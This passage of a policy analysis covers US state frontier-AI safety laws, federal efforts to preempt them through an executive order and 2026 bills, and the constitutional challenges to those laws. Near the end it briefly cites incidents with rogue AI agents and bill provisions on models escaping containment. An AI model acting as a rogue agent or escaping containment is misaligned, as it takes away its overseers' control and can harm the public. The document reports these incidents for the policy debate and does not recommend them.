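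None of the laws accepts compliance with the EU Code of Practice as a substitute for meeting its own requirements. New York and Illinois only repeat SB 53's clause requiring developers to describe their use of international standards.

### Why the laws converged

CSIS compared nine bills and frameworks, including the EU Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks, but that they differ on which models, companies and harms the rules should cover.

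The second half of that finding has less bearing on the patchwork argument than it might appear to, because the widest gaps are between Europe and the United States. For instance, the European code covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which no American bill in the comparison does. Among the three enacted state laws, even the "what" is now nearly uniform. CSIS's account slightly overstates one match, because it gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline when the enacted text sets 72 hours.

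CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a version that industry would tolerate, legislators elsewhere moved quickly toward it. New York and a pending Massachusetts bill fit this well. Illinois fits it only in part, because legislators there kept an audit requirement that California and New York had both dropped. CSIS also points out that the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in every debate, and that state legislators coordinated with each other. The similarity between the laws is therefore not strong evidence that each state reached the same view independently, though the reason for it doesn't matter to a company trying to comply.

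In an October 2026 comparison published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This matches the main points of the table above.

Later state laws won't necessarily match California's. Michigan's pending bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train, if the developer had spent $100 million on computing over the previous year. It would require outside audits and let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. A company could be subject to it without being subject to California's, New York's or Illinois's law. But CSIS expects the bill to lose some of its unusual provisions if it advances, as New York's did.

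### California's laws on verification bodies and auditors

California still has no audit requirement, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could support one. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system for independent verification organizations, which assess the safety of AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

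SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the state's Government Operations Agency will run the system, set requirements for the verification organizations' expertise and independence, and convene working groups on safety standards. An earlier version, which the Assembly's privacy committee analyzed in July, would have created a commission to write a minimum standard for whether a model met California law and an advanced standard for whether it went well beyond the law. Failing to meet either standard would not by itself have made a company liable.

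McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. That is doubtful, since CSIS reported in its analysis through June that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted the same model.

These laws don't add to the patchwork yet, because no developer has to use them, but they could matter a great deal if more states begin to require audits. Frazier and Thierer's warning about a different auditor in every state has not come true. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and independent but not to be registered in any particular state, so an auditor on California's registry could presumably do the Illinois audit. The warning would come true if several states required audits and each accepted only auditors it had approved under its own standards.

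Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward more required or expected audits. She also said safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. That is a reason to hope other states borrow California's standards instead of writing their own.

### OpenAI's turn toward state laws

OpenAI supported both bills, two years after asking California to leave frontier safety to Congress. In a post on the day Newsom signed them, it said it still preferred a federal requirement for independent assessments. But it added that California could help set "the rules of the road" for a national assessment system, CIO Dive reports.

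*OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, who had written OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, called the strategy "reverse federalism." The idea is to get matching laws passed in the important states, so that companies follow one standard in practice and Congress has a model to adopt. Nair reports that OpenAI also endorsed California bills on children's safety and biological threats and was enlarging its state policy team. The article needs some caution because it appears to be machine-written and wrongly says that SB 813 mandates risk assessments.

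A company that supports reverse federalism gives up much of the Congress-only claim, because it can't want states to write the first draft of national policy and also maintain that they have no business regulating frontier models. It keeps the burden claim, since matching laws are meant to avoid differences. OpenAI's 2024 letter predicted a patchwork, but the two later frontier laws copied large parts of the first, which is consistent with reverse federalism.

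Nair argues that OpenAI is building a "regulatory moat" by supporting rules that only rich companies can afford. But by Nair's own account, OpenAI wants federal safety rules to apply only to the top laboratories and to exempt startups and openly released models. Rules that exempt startups can't do much to keep them out of the market. The criticism would be stronger if the thresholds for coverage fell, or if customers came to expect every AI company to pass the same audits.

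A more serious difficulty is that no state has promised to keep to California's template. Each legislature can add to it, and governors have some incentive to favor additions. At the July signing, Pritzker said the Illinois law would cement the state as a "national leader" on AI guardrails (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). A state can't easily claim to lead if it passes California's law unchanged. If ten more states each keep the common core and add a different duty, the laws might never conflict, but the combined national standard would have ten more duties for developers to meet.

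California's law, the template for the other two, could also change, for example if the state adopted the emergency shutdown power in Newsom's November recommendations. Legislators in New York and Illinois would then have to decide whether to amend their own laws to match.

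## The executive order of December 2025 and the constitutional case against state laws

After the moratorium failed in Congress, President Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, the same month Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws until one existed.

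Trump's first objection was that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for startups. This is a weak objection to frontier laws, since only three states have one, the texts largely match and startups escape most of the duties. He also complained that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The frontier laws contain nothing similar. His third complaint, that some states regulate beyond their borders, is more serious because it is a constitutional argument that a court could accept.

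### What the agencies have done

| Step in the order | Who had to act | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Publish a list of onerous state laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Not published by late June |
| Make states on that list ineligible for some broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No notice by late June |
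| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies | None | No list to base them on by late June |
| Consider a federal reporting standard that preempts state laws | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list to begin | Not due until the list appears |
| Explain when federal consumer law preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Draft published July 7 |
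| Recommend a federal law to Congress | Two White House advisers | None | Recommendations issued in March 2026 |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise, wrote in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Neither the Commerce list nor the broadband notice appears to have come out since.

SB 53 and RAISE are therefore not on any published federal list. The federal government does not appear to have sued over either of them, or over Illinois's SB 315. S&P Global reports that two Republican representatives, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on February 19 asking him to list RAISE along with Colorado's law. In the copy of the letter from Evans's office, they repeat the warning about a "patchwork of conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations."

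The Attorney General's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), gives the task force the sole job of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force is separate from a group the department formed in November 2026, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

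The FTC's draft uses an odd argument for preemption. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so if a state makes a developer change a model's truthful answers, the FTC argues, the state is requiring deception and federal law preempts the state's. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the executive order singled out Colorado's law as an example. But according to the news service Stateline, Colorado had repealed the provision in question before the draft appeared. The argument would not work against SB 53 anyway, because a company can publish a safety framework without changing any of its model's answers.

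### Why an order cannot displace a state law

The supremacy clause places the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes above state law, and an executive order is none of these. It directs federal officials, and it can override state law only where Congress or the Constitution has given the executive branch that power. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state AI laws therefore stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that putting a law on the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws would not invalidate it. Winning an injunction could take months or years.

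Each step in the order thus needs legal authority from outside it. The task force can argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but there are no federal safety regulations on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with, so only constitutional arguments remain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF (2026)).

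The FCC step could matter most to SB 53, since it concerns a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models." But the commission's authority comes from communications law, and it is doubtful that this authority extends to AI developers. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* describes a 2016 case in which an appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband. Broadband is much closer to the commission's usual work than AI is.

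Even if a court ruled that an FCC standard preempted no state laws, California could still designate the standard for incident reports under SB 53's deemed compliance provision. However, a standard written to lighten the state's rules would probably not qualify.

The funding threat has limits too. It covers only "non-deployment funds," meaning broadband money left over after a state has paid for building its networks, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Congress decides what conditions come with federal money, and the Senate had already rejected a similar condition when it removed the moratorium. The order also dictated Commerce's conclusion by requiring its notice to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, before anyone had shown that they do. A state could reasonably question in court whether a safety framework for frontier models has anything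 to do with building broadband networks.

### What the Colorado case decided

Colorado's AI law was the only state AI law Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, 2026, before it took effect. The company brought free speech, due process, equal protection and dormant commerce clause claims, according to National Law Review. xAI complained of "onerous, nationwide requirements" in a passage quoted in News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

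Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The executive order had listed interstate commerce first among the grounds for suing, but according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department's complaint does not mention the law's effects on other states.

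The court has not ruled on any of these claims. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and xAI agreed not to seek a preliminary injunction until he had written the state's rules. On April 27, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines until it decides that future motion. In May, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The suit was still pending in October, and a hearing on the new rules was due on October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

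The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on Colorado, but the state had doubts about its law long before. EPIC, a privacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had already tried to amend it in 2025. Even a complete federal victory on equal protection would have had little effect on SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination.

The department came closer to making the patchwork argument in Minnesota, where xAI was challenging a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. In August 2026 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The department invoked the December order and objected that the ban would cover an artificial image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool," according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).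 It also warned about a patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law, as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* notes. The judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

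### The dormant commerce clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this power also limits the states when Congress has not acted, and lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. The doctrine appeals to opponents of state AI laws because a court could apply it without a new federal statute.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, develops the argument in a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It concedes that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine but calls it "far from dormant." The firm and others who make this argument draw on three tests:

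- **Discrimination.** A state may not favor its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. Courts strike down nearly all laws that do.
- **Excessive burden.** A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).
- **Control outside the state.** A state may not directly regulate business that takes place wholly elsewhere.

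*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed the doctrine. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians get almost all their pork from other states, so farmers in those states would bear most of the cost. Pork producers said the ban would raise farm costs by about 9 percent and in practice dictate how farmers outside California raised pigs. They did not claim that California was protecting its own farmers.

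The Court ruled for California. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. Writing for the Court, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere. He read the older cases on out-of-state control as mostly about protectionism.

The Court rejected the excessive burden claim 5 to 4, but the majority could not agree on a reason. Three of its justices thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral interest in how people treat animals. Four, including Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas from the first group, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Amy Coney Barrett and the four dissenters thought the producers had plausibly alleged such a burden, giving the producers five votes on that question. Six justices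 also wanted to keep the balancing test in some form. The firm is therefore right that the doctrine survived, though a challenger has to win on burden or discrimination and can't rely on out-of-state effects alone.

### Applying the tests to SB 53

SB 53 easily passes the discrimination test. It treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and since most leading laboratories are in California, the state put much of the burden on its own companies. The closest thing to favoritism in the three frontier laws is New York's exemption for academic research at its own colleges, which would matter only if a university in another state trained a model of frontier size.

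The burden test requires more evidence. Suppose SB 53 cost a company $5 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers. A court would weigh this cost against the benefit to Californians of learning about dangerous models and being warned of serious incidents. Public safety is a more conventional state interest than the moral one in the pork case, so judges should find it easier to weigh. A challenger could fairly object that nobody has shown SB 53 prevents any catastrophe, but uncertainty about the benefits is not enough, because the challenger would have to show that the costs *clearly* exceed them.

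The best precedent for the patchwork argument is probably *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing between the two states would have had to change the truck's mudguards. The Court struck down the Illinois law. Those two rules conflicted, whereas the frontier laws only duplicate each other or stack. Gorsuch also treated cases about trucks and trains as a special group, so a developer would first have to persuade a court that a case about AI models belongs in that group.

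Legal scholars were skeptical of a broad version of this argument well before states passed AI laws. In *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001), Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes criticized judges for striking down state internet laws on the ground that a website is visible everywhere. They pointed out that states have always regulated products and conduct with effects elsewhere, and that differences between state laws are a normal result of federalism. Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh later argued in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that technology for locating users reduces the problem further, because a company can often apply a state's rule to people in that state alone.

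Their point about location applies to some AI rules but not others. A developer can switch off a feature for users in one state, but that doesn't answer Kevin Frazier's objection to state rules on training. A disclosure duty doesn't require developers to treat users differently by state. When a company publishes a framework for California, people in Ohio can read it too, but they get the same model they would have had without the law.

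Even so, parts of SB 53 reach well beyond California. The law's definition of a frontier developer does not mention the state, whereas New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. As written, this applies even to a large developer that uses a new model only in its Texas offices, where nobody in California can buy or use it. The pork law, by contrast, applied to meat sold in the state. A court might well narrow the reporting duty, or excuse a company with no real connection to California, while leaving the rest of SB 53 in force.

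SB 1047 would have been easier to challenge because of its ban on unreasonably risky releases. A challenger would still have had to overcome the pork ruling, which upheld a law that also changed what producers did nationwide. The constitutional argument is therefore strongest against laws that control training or release, and none of the three enacted laws does either.

A free speech challenge may threaten SB 53 more than one based on interstate commerce. Trump's order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that make AI developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which seems to target disclosure laws like SB 53. Courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, but they are warier of making companies give opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state requirement that websites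 assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful content. A developer could compare SB 53's risk assessments to that requirement. California could answer that its law concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't push companies to suppress lawful speech.

A case about another California law may give some guidance. xAI challenged a requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a judge refused to block it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Opponents of frontier laws could face the same criticism, since much of the case that a patchwork is costly has had the same weakness. The ruling is preliminary, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute,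 a free speech group, filed a brief there in July defending the public's need for transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

A dispute in Utah in early 2026 helps show whether the administration objected to differences between state laws or to any state frontier law. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. Apart from the child protection plans, it closely resembled the laws in California and New York.

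In February the White House told Utah's Senate leadership in a short memo that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 because the bill went against the administration's AI agenda. It also called the bill "unfixable." Fiefia defended the bill as a modest transparency measure and argued that states should not have to wait for Congress before protecting children and the public.

The White House called the Utah bill unfixable, which ruled out amending it. If its main worry had been divergence between state laws, it could have asked Utah to copy SB 53 and accept reports already filed in California, which would have meant almost no extra work for developers. It could also have asked Fiefia to keep only the child protection plans, since Trump's own order had said that the administration's proposed federal law should leave state child safety laws alone.

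The memo is better evidence for the view that only Congress should regulate frontier models than for a concern about the cost of complying with differing rules. It could still be read as an objection to the patchwork, because a third state law creates a third regulator and a third legislature that can later amend its text. Someone who expects state laws to drift apart might therefore oppose even an exact copy. But this reasoning applies to every state frontier law, however well it matches the others, so in practice it is hard to distinguish from the view that only Congress should regulate these models.

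HB 286 did not become law. The White House's opposition probably had particular influence in a Republican legislature, but it had less effect elsewhere. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

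## Federal bills of 2026: from suspending state laws to leaving stronger ones in place

Unlike an executive order, a federal statute can displace state law, and members of Congress made several attempts to write such a statute in 2026. In June the leading proposal would have suspended state laws on frontier AI for three years. By December the three most serious bills all left stronger state laws in force.

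None of these proposals is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress.

| Proposal | State frontier rules it would displace | For how long | Main federal duties or powers | Could states go further? |
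|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Not on model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Rules on developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, emergency orders to halt a model | Not in those three areas |
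| Anthropic's draft (October) | Frontier laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Until Congress acted again | Outside evaluations, federal lawsuits to block a model | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (December) | None that are stronger | Not applicable | Independent evaluations, power to block a model | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (December) | None that are stronger | Not applicable | Federal approval before release | Yes |
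| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | None that are stronger | Not applicable | Government safety standards, government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

Early in 2026, the White House released its National AI Policy Framework, the recommendations that Trump's December order had requested. The framework called on Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Federal AI Preemption Is Still Aspirational*. In March, Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would have limited state regulation of AI development but kept some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This was consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'.

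### The June draft and its three-year suspension

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. In an op-ed that day, they cited the need for uniform rules as one of their reasons, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Section 121 of the draft would have preempted state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The section exempted laws of general application, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. It would have expired three years after enactment. The sponsors' summary gave no such limit for the federal duties in the rest of the draft, so companies could have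 faced both federal and state rules after the section expired.

A document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and "preempt" California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, which covers watermarking. Roll Call points out that the draft made no such distinction. The two groups differed in what would have replaced the state laws. Companies would have had federal duties much like those in SB 53, but for AB 2013 the draft offered only a pilot program to design a template for documenting models. States could no longer have enforced the laws in either group.

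Suppose Congress had enacted the draft on January 15, 2027. The federal column below follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| State law | What the state could not enforce until January 15, 2030 | Federal rule in its place | Effect on a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Nearly the same duties, with incident reports going to CAISI, plus outside audits | More work, because California requires no audit |
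| RAISE Act | The same duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports within 15 days, plus outside audits | Slower reports, but new audits |
| SB 315 | The same duties as RAISE, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Incident reports within 15 days, plus audits by federally licensed organizations | Slower reports, but stricter audits |

The audits would have been stricter because the licensed organizations, which the draft called independent verification organizations, would have had to judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate, while an Illinois auditor only checks whether the company followed it. The maximum fine was also higher, at $1 million a day. Only the reporting deadlines were more lenient.

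The table assumes that the draft would have preempted all three state laws completely, as Trahan's office intended, but the text was less clear. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new model, and California could have argued that this regulates deployment, which the draft left to the states. Some incident reports also concern what a model does after release. A court would have had to decide which parts of each law regulated development, and in the meantime companies might have had to comply with both state and federal rules.

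The expiry date made the draft easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium, but three years is still a long time in this field.

### The July bill: fewer subjects, no expiry date

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Going from draft to bill took seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, calls fast for Congress on any subject. In a summary, the sponsors listed avoiding a patchwork of state regulations as one purpose of the bill's uniform standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

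The preemption clause is section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, and the results of their tests
- having outsiders audit or verify their work on those risks
- reporting safety incidents to any government body

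States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. The preemption was narrower than June's clause, which covered all state laws regulating model development. But it had no expiry date, so states would have been barred from regulating the subjects it covered until Congress changed the law.

Most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 falls within the three areas. The word "new" makes the result less certain, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. But reading "new" as any duty that general law doesn't already impose better fits the ban on *enforcing* such laws. The sponsors could have avoided this ambiguity by naming the three statutes.

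The federal duties were in some ways tougher than the states'. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois. They also had to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report only if the access causes death or injury. The bill copied much of the Illinois audit and the New York registration system. It also gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which none of the three states has set.

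The bill defined large frontier developers by spending as well as revenue. The thresholds were $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A laboratory with $20 million in yearly revenue that spent $1.2 billion on models in that time would therefore need a framework and an audit, though the state laws would require neither. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period would also need a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

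The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The argument from federal expertise is most convincing for this part of the bill, because the Secretary could draw on classified intelligence and include it in a secret annex for Congress, which a state emergency office could not do.

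Section 9 gives much less support to the claim that only Congress should regulate these models than its supporters might expect. The clause clearly covers state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which cause the least trouble outside the state. It doesn't plainly preempt a state law that lets a governor shut down a model, a power that California's governor recommended in November, though a court might still find that such a law interfered with the Secretary's emergency power.

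Another weakness was that the bill set no start date for section 9, so the section would apparently have taken effect on enactment. If Congress had passed the bill on February 1, 2027, California would have lost the power to enforce its framework rule that day, but the federal framework would not have been due until February 1, 2028. Commerce would have had until July 31, 2027 to set up a way to receive incident reports. Congress could fix this with a sentence delaying preemption of each state rule until the matching federal duty applies.

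The July bill dropped the June draft's promise of reinstatement and double back pay for employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. California's and Illinois's whistleblower sections would probably have survived, because section 9 covers disclosures by developers and does not mention their employees.

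### One standard, and who could change it

The sponsors' case was partly about cost and partly about competence. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan's office argued that the federal government should set standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and that it can implement them better. The June draft backed this claim with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. This was a more practical answer to the shortage of experts than anything in OpenAI's 2024 letter. Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* adds that frontier models and their cybersecurity problems fall directly within the federal government's purview.

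Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." In a statement quoted by Roll Call, he said the June draft would turn today's floor of state laws into a federal ceiling and stop legislators from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think its protections justified blocking state protections.

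The July bill would have left states some enforcement power. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. Californians would still have had enforceable rules, with larger penalties than SB 53's, but California would have lost the power to change those rules.

The July bill required the Under Secretary to review the framework requirements every year and update them as necessary. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported the bill partly for this kind of flexibility. He said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." But an Under Secretary could also write weak requirements, and a state that disagreed could do nothing about it. The bill's thresholds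 for coverage were less flexible, since the department could raise them but not lower them.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups opposed the June draft, as did labor and civil society. Because the draft proposed a single federal rule, the opposition from industry groups suggests that differing state laws were not their only complaint.

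Bullock objects that the broad preemption in the June draft outweighs the draft's benefits. This is probably the hardest objection for the sponsors to answer, because someone can accept their case for federal duties and still make it. Congress can create those duties, hire the experts and give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers without displacing any state law. Preemption therefore needs a separate justification, and the differences between three similar state statutes are a fairly weak one.

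### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, the draft would have displaced SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act while exempting child safety laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

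That addition closed the gap in section 9. A shutdown order that affects the whole country should arguably come from a national government, so Anthropic's clause followed the Congress-only claim more closely than the July bill did. But the draft gave the federal government little power to issue such an order itself. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.

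The draft also required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also preempted state law, any stronger rule would have needed a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time."

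This objection is decisive against the draft as leaked. The usual case for federal control is that federal officials know more and can act for everyone, but under this draft they could neither write standards nor stop a model on their own authority. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research.

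Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. This is plausible because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier wanted a federal transparency standard in place before it superseded state laws. But the leaked text preempted state law without giving federal regulators the means to keep up with the technology.

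### The December bills

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in Transformer, compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, and the article calls this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable."

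The bills' requirements differ a good deal. MONITOR would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organizations for evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

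The sponsors probably dropped the ceiling for several reasons. In October, Hashim thought a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and warnings from employees had changed what Congress might accept. On September 16 a coalition that included consumer groups, AI safety organizations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards and a federal floor. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

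That month, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media and could not repeat the mistake with AI. He favored independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law so that the requirement would apply to every company. His argument supports a national minimum but doesn't justify barring states from requiring more.

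The coalition behind the bills has changed too. The Washington Legal Foundation commentary on the June Obernolte-Trahan draft argued that preempting state laws would take bipartisan compromise, which the draft attempted. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats will control Congress from January, so a Democrat writing a bill in December 2026 has less reason to offer preemption in return for Republican support than Trahan did in June.

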